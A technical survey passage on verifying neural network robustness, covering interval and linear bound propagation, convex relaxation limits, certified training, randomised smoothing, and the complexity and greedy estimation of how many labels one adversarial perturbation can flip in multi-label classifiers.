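The simplest shape is a box, which gives each unit a lowest and a highest value and says nothing else. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these ranges layer by layer. With each range stored as a centre μ and a radius r, an affine layer with weights W and biases b produces

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

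Intervals are exact for a single affine layer under an ℓ∞ budget, because each output interval's radius is ε times the dual norm of the corresponding weights, as in the formula for linear classifiers. They lose precision when several units depend on the same input, because separate intervals don't capture how the units' values are related.

Take the score

s(x) = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

on the interval from −1 to 1, which is the ball of radius 1 around 0. The two ReLUs add up to |x|, so the true minimum is 0.5 and no attack exists. Intervals give each ReLU the range from 0 to 1, and the lower bound is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Reaching that value would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The analyst has neither a certificate nor an attack.

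For a general budget ε, the true minimum is 1.5 − ε and the interval bound is 1.5 − 2ε. Interval bounds therefore certify only budgets below 0.75, half the true distance of 1.5. Rewriting the network would not completely remove this gap. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Mirman and colleagues that no ReLU network computing |x| has exact interval bounds on every interval.

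With several classes, the bound also depends on whether the verifier subtracts the scores before or after bounding them. Suppose "cat" scores h + 0.5 and "dog" scores h, where h lies between 0 and 1. The margin is always 0.5, but bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of −0.5, because it combines the lowest "cat" score, 0.5, with the highest "dog" score, 1. Verifiers avoid this by folding the subtraction into the last affine layer and bounding the margin against every other class directly.

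### The triangle around one ReLU

A tighter relaxation keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU receives a value v between l and u and outputs z. If l is at least 0, then z = v, and if u is at most 0, then z = 0. Such a unit is stable and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the graph of z = max(0, v) bends at 0. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

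z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The top edge is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. It is furthest from the ReLU at v = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). The gap is ½ for a range from −1 to 1 and 0.05 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1.

All the constraints are now linear, so minimising the score is a linear program. In the worked example, the ReLUs receive x and −x, both between −1 and 1. Their outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because x cancels, so the score is at least 0.5. The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum here and certifies the classifier.

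They do so because the example has a single input and both ReLUs have weights of the same sign. Baader and colleagues proved that triangles are exact for any convex piecewise linear function of one variable written as a sum of ReLUs in this way. The same argument covers concave functions such as this score.

The triangles require bounds l and u for every unit. In the first hidden layer these follow from the budget, but in deeper layers they have to be computed first. Finding the tightest bounds the relaxation allows takes two linear programs per unit, so a network with 10,000 ReLUs needs up to 20,000 programs for each image before the final one.

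### Passing linear bounds backwards

Weng and colleagues avoided linear programs by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each unstable ReLU. In their method, Fast-Lin, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle and the lower line is uv/(u − l), which is parallel to it and passes through the origin. A lower bound on the score then takes four steps:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
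2. Replace each unstable ReLU by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Replace each stable ReLU by v or 0.
3. The result is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat step 2 there, and continue back to the network's input.
4. The score is now at least a·x + c throughout the ball. The lowest value of that expression is its value at the centre minus ε times the dual norm of a.

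The last step reuses the formula for a linear classifier, so the method works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Contributions from the same input can cancel before the minimisation, which is impossible with interval bounds. On larger networks, Weng and colleagues obtained certified distances within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%, with a method that ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. It took tens of seconds on one processor core for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

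CROWN and DeepPoly, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, allow a different lower line λv for each unit. The slope λ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the usual rule picks 1 if u exceeds −l and 0 otherwise. For the score max(0, x) + 0.2 on the interval from −1 to 1, λ = 0 and the interval bound both give the exact minimum of 0.2, while λ = 1 gives −0.8, so a linear bound with the wrong slope can be worse than the interval bound. For max(0, x) − x + 0.2, λ = 1 gives the exact minimum. Later versions of CROWN therefore adjust the slopes by gradient steps. Every setting gives a valid bound, so an analyst can stop adjusting at any time.

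Loose ranges in early layers also weaken the final result. Let z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = max(0, −x). On the same interval, the two-layer score 1 − max(0, z₁ + z₂ − ½) has a true minimum of 0.5.

| Method | Range for the second layer's input | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Intervals for the ranges, backward pass for the score | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
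| Backward passes throughout | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row shows CROWN-IBP, a compromise that skips the backward passes for the hidden layers. It still certifies the classifier here, but the margin it proves is half the true margin.

### The single-neuron barrier

Each of these methods relaxes every ReLU separately, and none can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the triangles with the tightest ranges. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* for a broad family of verifiers, including those that solve the dual problem, in which any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. The best dual value equals the value of the linear program, so solving the dual can save time but cannot give a better bound than the linear program.

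Salman and colleagues then measured how good the limit is. They solved the full linear program, including the programs for the hidden units' ranges, on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives their bounds on the robust error of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish, so two of its entries are ranges.

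| Training | ε | Errors found by PGD | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast greedy relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On bounds from a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the true robust error is at most 34.4%, so the best relaxation overstates it by at least 27 percentage points. Most of the computation went into improving on the greedy method by about 10 points. The bound is much better in the third row because that network learned weights for which the relaxation is nearly tight.

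The distances follow a similar pattern, although Salman and colleagues computed them for only ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the bounds. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Part of each gap may come from PGD missing a nearer attack.

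### What relaxations can and cannot express

A barrier for existing networks might disappear if someone found a better way to write the same function as a network. Baader and colleagues showed that this fails even for max(x, y). The usual network computes it as y + max(0, x − y). On inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives the upper bound

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. They proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof zooms in on a point of the line x = y, choosing a neighbourhood so small that any ReLU that switches there does so exactly on that line. Within the neighbourhood, the triangle analysis of the whole network is no tighter than that of a network with one ReLU, and the calculation above shows that one ReLU is not enough.

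The theorem is surprising at first, because max(x, y) never decreases in either input, so its values at two corners of a box give its range there. But the theorem concerns only exact bounds. An earlier result that Baader and colleagues cite shows that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds correct to within that tolerance. Nothing guarantees that such a network is small or that training would find it.

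Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several units of a layer together. In the example, z = max(0, x − y) cannot exceed 1 − y, because y + z is the larger of the two inputs, which is at most 1. Adding that inequality lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1, the exact answer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives this construction and extends it to the maximum of any number of inputs.

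They also show that considering units together is not enough in general. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and a first layer that computes

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network outputs |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but whenever u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is at most 1, so the true minimum of the output is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. A relaxation that passes convex sets from layer to layer cannot exclude that point, no matter how many units it bounds jointly, so its lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the gap between this bound and the true minimum to at least 1,000.

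Relaxing several layers jointly removes this failure, but Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, still fails on some network. They insert layers that only copy their input between the two halves of the network, until the halves are too far apart to be relaxed together. These theorems do not depend on P ≠ NP, and they apply even to relaxations that are too slow to compute in practice. Splitting the input region into suitable pieces, as branch-and-bound verifiers do, makes exact bounds possible again.

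Semidefinite relaxations are another way to keep track of relations between units. The equation z = max(0, v) holds exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. The last condition contains products of unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix M, and requires w·Mw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Every matrix of actual products satisfies this. Since M includes products of different units, the relaxation keeps information that is lost when each unit has a separate triangle, and Salman and colleagues note that it falls outside their barrier. But M is large, with about 100 million entries for 10,000 units. Salman and colleagues were also unsure how to extend the method to operations such as max-pooling, which image networks use to keep the largest of several neighbouring values.

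### Training on the bounds

Interval and linear bounds consist of additions, multiplications and maxima, so software can differentiate them with respect to the network's weights and use them in training. For each training image, the program computes a lower bound on the margin against every rival class and uses these bounds in cross-entropy in place of the real margins. Cross-entropy falls as the margins rise, so the result is an upper bound on the loss under the worst perturbation. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the perturbation PGD finds, which never exceeds the worst-case loss.

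In the worked example, PGD can find the true lowest margin of 0.5, which gives a two-class loss of log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.47. The interval margin of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97. Training to lower the interval loss favours weights that keep the intervals tight, which restricts what the network can learn. Training is also unstable at first. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that Gowal and colleagues, who introduced interval training, had to raise ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

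Interval bounds usually train better networks than tighter relaxations do, even though tighter bounds penalise fewer impossible attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* places intervals at the core of all recent leading methods. Baader and colleagues report an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who identified two properties that a bound needs for effective training. The first is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights does not make the bound jump. The second concerns sensitivity, which is how strongly the bound reacts to such changes. Of the relaxations they examined, only intervals did well on both.

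The score max(0, x) + 0.2, with x ranging from about −1 to 1, shows how the bound can jump. When u rises from just below −l to just above it, CROWN's usual rule switches the slope from 0 to 1, and the bound drops from 0.2 to −0.8. The network has barely changed, and the interval bound stays at 0.2. Gradient descent cannot account for the drop because the gradient before the switch does not reflect it.

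That explanation is about optimisation, so it leaves open whether tighter bounds would produce better networks if training on them were reliable. Baader and colleagues suspect that they would, at least where the tighter relaxation can express more functions. Tuning experiments by Kaulen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best CROWN-IBP settings kept a share of the tighter bound until the end of training, but at 8/255 that share had to fall almost to zero.

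The leading methods now combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss, while CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss. With a weight of 0.1 on the intervals, their losses in the worked example are about 0.52 and 0.51. SABR instead computes interval bounds on a small box around the attack that PGD found. On the box from 0.6 to 1, both ReLUs are stable and the interval bound is exactly 0.5, so the loss stays at 0.47. None of these methods guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so certificates have to come from separate verification after training, usually with branch and bound.

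### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) added a teacher network to CC-IBP. The teacher is trained only on PGD attacks, and training penalizes the certified network when the values in its last hidden layer differ from the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy (on unaltered images) from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. The results below are averages over six training runs, with a verifier that had up to ten minutes per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

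| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they differ by little more than a percentage point, so the exact answer for these networks is almost known. The tradeoff is a lower clean accuracy, 55% compared with 78% for the teacher.

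The teachers show why we shouldn't read too much into a missing certificate. The 2/255 teacher kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the certified network, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. It certified none for the 8/255 teacher.

Progress has been uneven. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with equal effort and compared the full range of trade-offs each offers between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the four methods differed only modestly, and the original interval method and CROWN-IBP were still among the best for some trade-offs. At smaller budgets, SABR tended to give higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP gave slightly higher certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where architectures with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 do better.

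Published figures are probably somewhat optimistic as well. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on test-set results. When Kaulen's team repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on images held back from the training set, every method's trade-offs got worse.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the original. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, it cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, the distance is about 1. The analyst estimates p from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty, and De Palma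 notes that the method is most effective for ℓ2 budgets. The original classifier may still be wrong very close to x, because a small enough patch of errors hardly affects the vote. But smoothing only requires running the classifier, whereas bound propagation needs a rule for each type of layer. According to *Position* (2025), this severely restricted the usable architectures until recently.

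## Counting how many labels one perturbation can flip

The searches and certificates described so far concern a single decision. A multi-label classifier makes m decisions, and the attacker has only one perturbation to change them.

Yang and colleagues define attackability at an input x as the largest number of labels that one perturbation within the budget can flip. Let y_j be 1 if label j should be on and −1 if it should be off, and let h_j be its score, so that y_j h_j(x) is the label's margin. For a set T of labels, take the smallest perturbation r that satisfies

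y_j h_j(x + r) ≤ 0 for every label j in T,

y_j h_j(x + r) > 0 for every other label.

These constraints make the labels in T wrong and keep the rest right. If the length of r is at most ε, the attacker can flip T. The attackability is the size of the largest set the attacker can flip.

The constraint on the other labels does not affect this maximum, because every perturbation makes some set of labels wrong and leaves the rest right. The constraint matters to an attacker who wants to preserve certain labels, like the stalkerware makers who keep the GPS-tracking label. Song, Jin and colleagues studied that kind of attack in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Their attacker chooses some labels to flip and others to keep, and the combination may be impossible.

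A label that is already wrong counts toward the total even when the budget is zero. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* gives this total for one input, while *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) takes the total's expected value over the data to get one number per classifier.

### Three labels in a plane

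Suppose the input has two coordinates and three labels are correctly on. The score of label j after a perturbation r is 0.1 + w_j·r, with the unit weight vectors

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point 120° apart. Each label on its own is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from its boundary.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
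| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| (−0.1, −0.17) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |

Flipping labels 1 and 2 requires their scores to sum to at most 0. That sum is 0.2 + (w₁ + w₂)·r, and w₁ + w₂ has length 1, so r must have a length of at least 0.2. No perturbation, however large, can flip all three labels, because the weight vectors add up to zero, so the three scores always sum to 0.3 and cannot all be 0 or less.

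The count depends on the angles between the weight vectors. If all three pointed the same way, a budget of 0.1 would flip every label. If they were perpendicular, which requires a third input coordinate, flipping all three labels would require a budget of 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17.

### Why the count is NP-hard

Yang and colleagues call the problem NP-hard because it is a mixed-integer program, with a yes/no variable for each label and continuous variables for the perturbation. But some mixed-integer programs are easy to solve, and neither their main text nor their supplement contains a reduction that would prove this one is hard. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, for example, the squared length of the smallest perturbation that flips a set of labels is the sum of the squared distances to those labels' decision boundaries. The attacker can then flip the most labels by starting with the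 nearest boundary and continuing in order of distance until the budget runs out.

The claim is nevertheless true, even for linear classifiers, and a short reduction from 3-SAT proves it. Take a formula with k variables and n clauses. The classifier has one input rⱼ for each variable and one extra input r₀, all starting at 0. Every label starts on, with a margin of 1, and the labels flip under these conditions:

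- For each variable, one label flips when rⱼ ≥ 1 and another when rⱼ ≤ −1.
- For each clause, one label flips when the sum of its three literals plus 2r₀ is at least 1. Here the literal xⱼ has the value rⱼ, and its negation has the value −rⱼ.

The problem is to decide whether one perturbation can flip k + n labels within a budget of 1 in ℓ∞, √(k + 1) in ℓ2, or k + 1 in ℓ1.

The two labels of a variable can never flip together, so reaching k + n requires one flip from every variable and one from every clause. Every rⱼ must then be at least 1 or at most −1, which in each norm leaves a budget of at most 1 for r₀. A clause whose literals are all false has a literal sum of at most −3, and adding 2r₀ raises this to at most −1, so its label stays on. The signs of the rⱼ must therefore satisfy every clause. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives a perturbation with every rⱼ equal to 1 or −1 and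 r₀ = 1, which flips exactly k + n labels. (In ℓ2, a slightly larger rational budget avoids the square root. Flipping a false clause as well would take a length of at least √(k + 4).)

For the formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3), the classifier has four inputs and eight labels, and the target is five flips.

| (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₀) | Variable labels flipped | Clause 1 sum | Clause 2 sum | Total flipped |
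|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first row shows that the in-between values that made the Reluplex proof fail still satisfy every clause but do not flip the variable labels.

The problem is also in NP, because an analyst can check a proposed set of labels by finding the smallest perturbation that flips all of them. For a linear classifier, this means solving a linear program under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, or a convex quadratic program under the ℓ2 norm. Counting how many labels one perturbation can flip is therefore NP-complete, even though the smallest perturbation that flips a single label has the closed formula given for linear binary classifiers.

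### When the budget is large

In that reduction the budget is only just large enough. The count does not become easy even when the margins are tiny compared with the budget. The attacker can then flip any single label whose weights are not all zero, though there may be no direction that flips them all. A long enough step in direction u flips label j whenever y_j w_j·u is negative, so the attacker wants the direction that makes this quantity negative for as many labels as possible.

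This is the densest hemisphere problem, which is to find the hemisphere that contains the most points from a given set on a sphere. Each label is a point, placed in the direction that lowers its margin fastest, and the centre of the best hemisphere is the direction of the best attack. Johnson and Preparata, in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, trace the problem to political science, where each point represents one voter's preferences on d issues and the centre of the hemisphere is a position that many voters would support. They proved it NP-complete by a reduction from the problem of satisfying as many two-literal clauses as possible, using only points whose coordinates are −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 4.

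The construction also covers labels with positive margins. If a formula with v variables has a good enough assignment, some vector of length √(v + 2.25) has an inner product of at least 0.5 with every point that needs to be in the hemisphere. Giving every label a margin of 0.5 therefore preserves the answer for every ℓ2 budget of at least √(v + 2.25), including an unlimited one.

With an unlimited budget and arbitrary margins, finding the count is the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is to satisfy as many as possible of a set of linear inequalities that cannot all hold. *The complexity and approximability of finding maximum feasible subsystems of linear relations* (Amaldi and Kann, 1995) studies how closely fast algorithms can approximate the maximum. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) reports that a polynomial-time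 algorithm can always satisfy at least half the maximum number, but that none can get arbitrarily close to the maximum unless P = NP.

With a large enough budget, an attacker can flip at least half of the labels, which is within a factor of two of the most any attack could flip. Along a direction that is not perpendicular to any weight vector, each label flips either in that direction or in the opposite one, so one of the two flips at least half of them. This argument fails when the budget is limited, because the attacker may not be able to move far enough.

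Amaldi and colleagues add that minimising the number of violated inequalities is much harder to approximate than maximising the number satisfied, although both problems have the same best solution. Suppose an attack can flip 98 of 100 labels. A search guaranteed to reach at least half the maximum might flip only 49. That would leave 51 labels unchanged, compared with 2 under the best attack, so the guarantee is of little use to a defender who cares how many labels survive.

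### When there are few inputs or few labels

For a linear classifier with a fixed number of inputs, the count takes polynomial time. The label boundaries divide the space of perturbations into regions, and every perturbation in a region flips the same labels. In the planar example, three lines make seven regions. No label flips in the triangle around the starting point, one flips in each of three regions, and two flip in each of the other three; all three flip in none of them. An analyst can find the shortest perturbation in each region, discard the regions where it exceeds the budget, and take the highest number of flips among the rest.

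In d dimensions, m boundaries make at most about mᵈ regions, as with the first layer of a ReLU network. For an unlimited budget, Johnson and Preparata gave an algorithm that takes on the order of m^(d−1) log m steps and recommended it for d up to about 4. The exponent probably has to depend on d, since *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that the maximum feasible subsystem problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by d. In ℓ2, the rank of the weight matrix can replace d, because any part of the perturbation perpendicular to all the weight vectors uses up budget without changing a score.

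An exact count is also easier to compute when there are few labels. For a linear classifier, each possible set T requires solving one convex program. With 16 labels there are only 65,536 sets, so an exact count is practical for individual inputs, however many coordinates they have. With 27 labels there are about 134 million sets. Going through the sets one by one doesn't make the problem tractable for a neural network, because finding the smallest perturbation for even one set is NP-hard.

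### Greedy Attack Space Expansion

Yang and colleagues avoid searching every set by adding one label at a time. They first replace the count with a function of the set S of labels to attack,

ψ(S) = |S| − g(S),

where g(S) is the squared ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that flips S. A high value means many flipped labels for a small perturbation. (As printed, g(S) is a minimum over all subsets of S, including the empty set, which costs nothing. Their algorithm and proof only make sense if the perturbation has to flip all of S.)

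Plain greedy search runs a separate attack for every label it might add and picks a cheap one. Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE) replaces those trial attacks with a ratio. Starting with S empty and r = 0, it repeats these steps:

1. For each label j outside S, compute |y_j h_j(x + r)| / ‖∇h_j(x + r)‖₂, where ∇h_j is the gradient of the label's score.
2. Choose at random among the labels with the smallest ratios and add the chosen label to S.
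3. Run a targeted attack, such as projected gradient descent, to find a small perturbation that flips every label in S, and make it the new r.
4. Stop when the length of r reaches the budget or S contains every label.

The ratio is the distance formula for a linear classifier, applied at the current perturbed input. It assumes that a label flips when its score crosses 0. If the network outputs probabilities with a threshold of 0.5, the numerator must be the probability's distance from 0.5. Otherwise a label with probability 0.05 would look closer to flipping than one with probability 0.45.

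Plain greedy search needs (m + 1)k − k(k − 1)/2 − 1 attacks to collect k labels. With m = 20 and k = 5, that is 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 trial attacks plus 4 attacks to update r between rounds, for a total of 94. GASE needs only the 4 updates, though confirming that the fifth label fits within the budget takes one more attack. GASE also computes a gradient for each remaining label in every round, which takes much less computation than an attack with many steps.

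In the planar example, all three ratios start at 0.1. Suppose GASE picks label 1. The attack finds r = (−0.1, 0), and the ratios of the other two labels rise to 0.15. If GASE then picks label 2, the attack needs a perturbation of length 0.2. The ratio of label 3 is now 0.3, which is below the budget of 1, but no perturbation flips all three labels. The ratio measures only the distance to one label's boundary, not whether moving there would flip back labels already in S.

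The stopping rule can also make GASE overcount. With a budget of 0.15, GASE adds the second label, finds that the perturbation is too long, and stops with two labels in S, although the true count is 1. With a budget of 1, it would add the third label too, and an implementation that didn't check the attack would report 3. A safe implementation discards any perturbation that exceeds the budget, runs the classifier on the last valid one, and counts the labels the classifier gets wrong. That count is a lower bound on attackability.

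Letting the attack in step 3 flip labels outside S also helps. If two labels have identical scores, no attack can flip one and keep the other, so a search that starts from single labels never reaches the pair, even though a small perturbation may flip both.

### The factor of one quarter

Yang and colleagues claim that randomised greedy search finds a set Ŝ with ψ(Ŝ) ≥ ¼ψ(S*), where S* is the best set, and that GASE has a similar guarantee. They rely on a theorem by Buchbinder and colleagues about submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. The claim also requires the inner attack to find the true smallest perturbation. Convex programming can do that for a linear classifier, but projected gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to.

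Submodularity fails when labels overlap. Take two labels with the same weight vector and a distance of 0.1. Flipping either one requires a perturbation with a squared size of 0.1² = 0.01, and the same perturbation flips both. Adding the second label raises ψ by 0.99 if S is empty but by 1 if S already contains the first, so the gain grows with S. Yang and colleagues count correlated labels as an advantage for GASE because an attack on one label tends to shift the other too, but the same correlation breaks the submodularity assumption behind the guarantee.

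The proof replaces each score with its linear approximation and then cites a result by Elenberg and colleagues. That result establishes only weak submodularity, but the one-quarter bound requires full submodularity.

Even where ψ is submodular, finding a set with a quarter of the best ψ does not guarantee flipping a quarter as many labels as the best set within the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.2 and the best set contains 8 labels and uses the whole budget, so its ψ is 8 − 0.2² = 7.96. A set of 3 labels that needs a perturbation of length 1 has ψ = 3 − 1² = 2, which is more than a quarter of 7.96, but its perturbation is five times the budget. The value of ψ also depends on the units of the input. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies g by 65,025, which can change the best set and make ψ negative for most others, while Buchbinder's theorem applies only to functions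 that are never negative.

Greedy search can find far fewer flips than are possible. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the budget is 0.2. One label flips at −0.1 and nineteen others flip at 0.11. A search that always takes the smallest ratio starts with the label at −0.1 and then cannot add any others, so it finds 1 flip instead of 19. Choosing at random among several low ratios can avoid this, and it makes sense to run the search several times and keep the highest count.

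### Experiments on four datasets

Yang and colleagues tested GASE on two linear support vector machines and two deep networks (Inception-V3).

| Dataset | Content | Instances | Labels | Average labels per instance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | Stalkerware apps | 966 | 16 | 2.07 | Linear |
| Genbase | Proteins | 662 | 27 | 1.25 | Linear |
| VOC2012 | Photographs | 17,125 | 20 | 1.39 | Inception-V3 |
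| Planet | Satellite images | 40,479 | 17 | 2.87 | Inception-V3 |

They compared it with four other ways of choosing labels:

- Plain greedy search runs every trial attack.
- Random search adds labels without looking at their cost.
- Oblivious search measures the cost of flipping each label alone, once, and takes the cheapest.
- Loss-guided search follows the gradient of the total classification loss and counts whatever flips.

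Each result is the average number of labels flipped at a given budget, taken over test inputs that the classifier had labelled entirely correctly. GASE and plain greedy search flipped clearly more labels than the other three methods, especially at small budgets, and GASE matched or beat plain greedy search. The pattern was the same for a second network, ResNet50, and for a different inner attack on Creepware.

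Loss-guided search did badly. Yang and colleagues explain that it can raise the loss by pushing labels that are already wrong further from the boundary. Every label in this comparison started out right, so those must be labels that the attack had flipped earlier.

These results show that GASE searches better than the simpler methods, and that the ratio, which takes little compute, does almost as well as trial attacks. The comparison includes no exact solutions, so we can't tell how close GASE comes to the true count. Creepware has 16 labels, so an exact count would have been feasible on at least some inputs. The Genbase figures are also limited because each protein is a string of yes/no features, and an attack of bounded ℓ2 length can return fractions that describe no real protein.

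### Low rank against adversarial training

The same study used GASE to compare two defences, adversarial training and a penalty on the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. The penalty shrinks the weights and pushes the matrix towards low rank, so that the labels share a few directions in the input space. In the networks, the penalty applied only to the last layer.

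On all four datasets, changing the penalty strength λ affected the number of wrong labels more than switching adversarial training on or off. Adversarial training alone made little difference, and combining both defences gave the most robustness. The comparison covered a range of penalty strengths but only turned adversarial training on or off, so it does not show that stronger adversarial training would also have had less effect than the penalty.

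The penalty reduced performance on unaltered inputs, which the table measures with F1 scores. F1 combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are reported. Micro F1 pools all labels, while macro F1 averages the scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Classifier | Micro F1, no penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | Macro F1, no penalty | Macro F1, λ = 0.1 |
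|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Genbase | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| VOC2012 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Planet | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

At λ = 0.01 the two image networks performed almost as well as before, but the Creepware classifier was already much worse. At λ = 0.1 the low macro scores suggest that all four classifiers could barely detect many of the labels. A label whose score hardly depends on the input is hard to flip, so some of the added robustness may come from this loss of function. In the extreme case, a classifier that answered "no" to every label on VOC2012 would get an average of 1.39 labels wrong at any budget, and it would score as very robust under GASE.

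Yang and colleagues predicted the benefit of low rank from a bound on the expected loss under attack. For a linear classifier, it has the form

average loss on clean training data + ε × max(1, σ) + terms that shrink as 1/√n,

where σ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix and n is the number of training examples. The rank appears only in the last group, which limits how much worse the classifier does on new data than on its training data. The same term is there when nobody attacks. The part that grows with the budget depends on σ, which the nuclear norm penalty also reduces.

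So the bound gives no reason to think that low rank by itself protects an individual input, and low rank can even make the input more vulnerable. Three labels with identical weight vectors form a matrix of rank 1, and a perturbation that flips one flips all three. The three labels at 120° form a matrix of rank 2, and their shared directions keep the third label from flipping.

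## The Soft Attackability Estimator

GASE, the greedy count of flipped labels, requires a budget and runs a new attack each time it adds a label. In a 2021 follow-up, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, Yang, Han and Zhang proposed the Soft Attackability Estimator (SAE), which takes less computation. It uses only the label scores and their gradients at the original input, so it requires neither a budget nor an attack.

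### From a step length to a score

Take a label that is on when its score h(x) is positive, and a direction r̃ of length 1. If the attacker moves a distance c in that direction, the score becomes approximately

h(x) + c (r̃·∇h(x)).

This first-order approximation is exact for a linear classifier. Setting it to zero gives the step that flips the label:

c = −h(x) / (r̃·∇h(x)).

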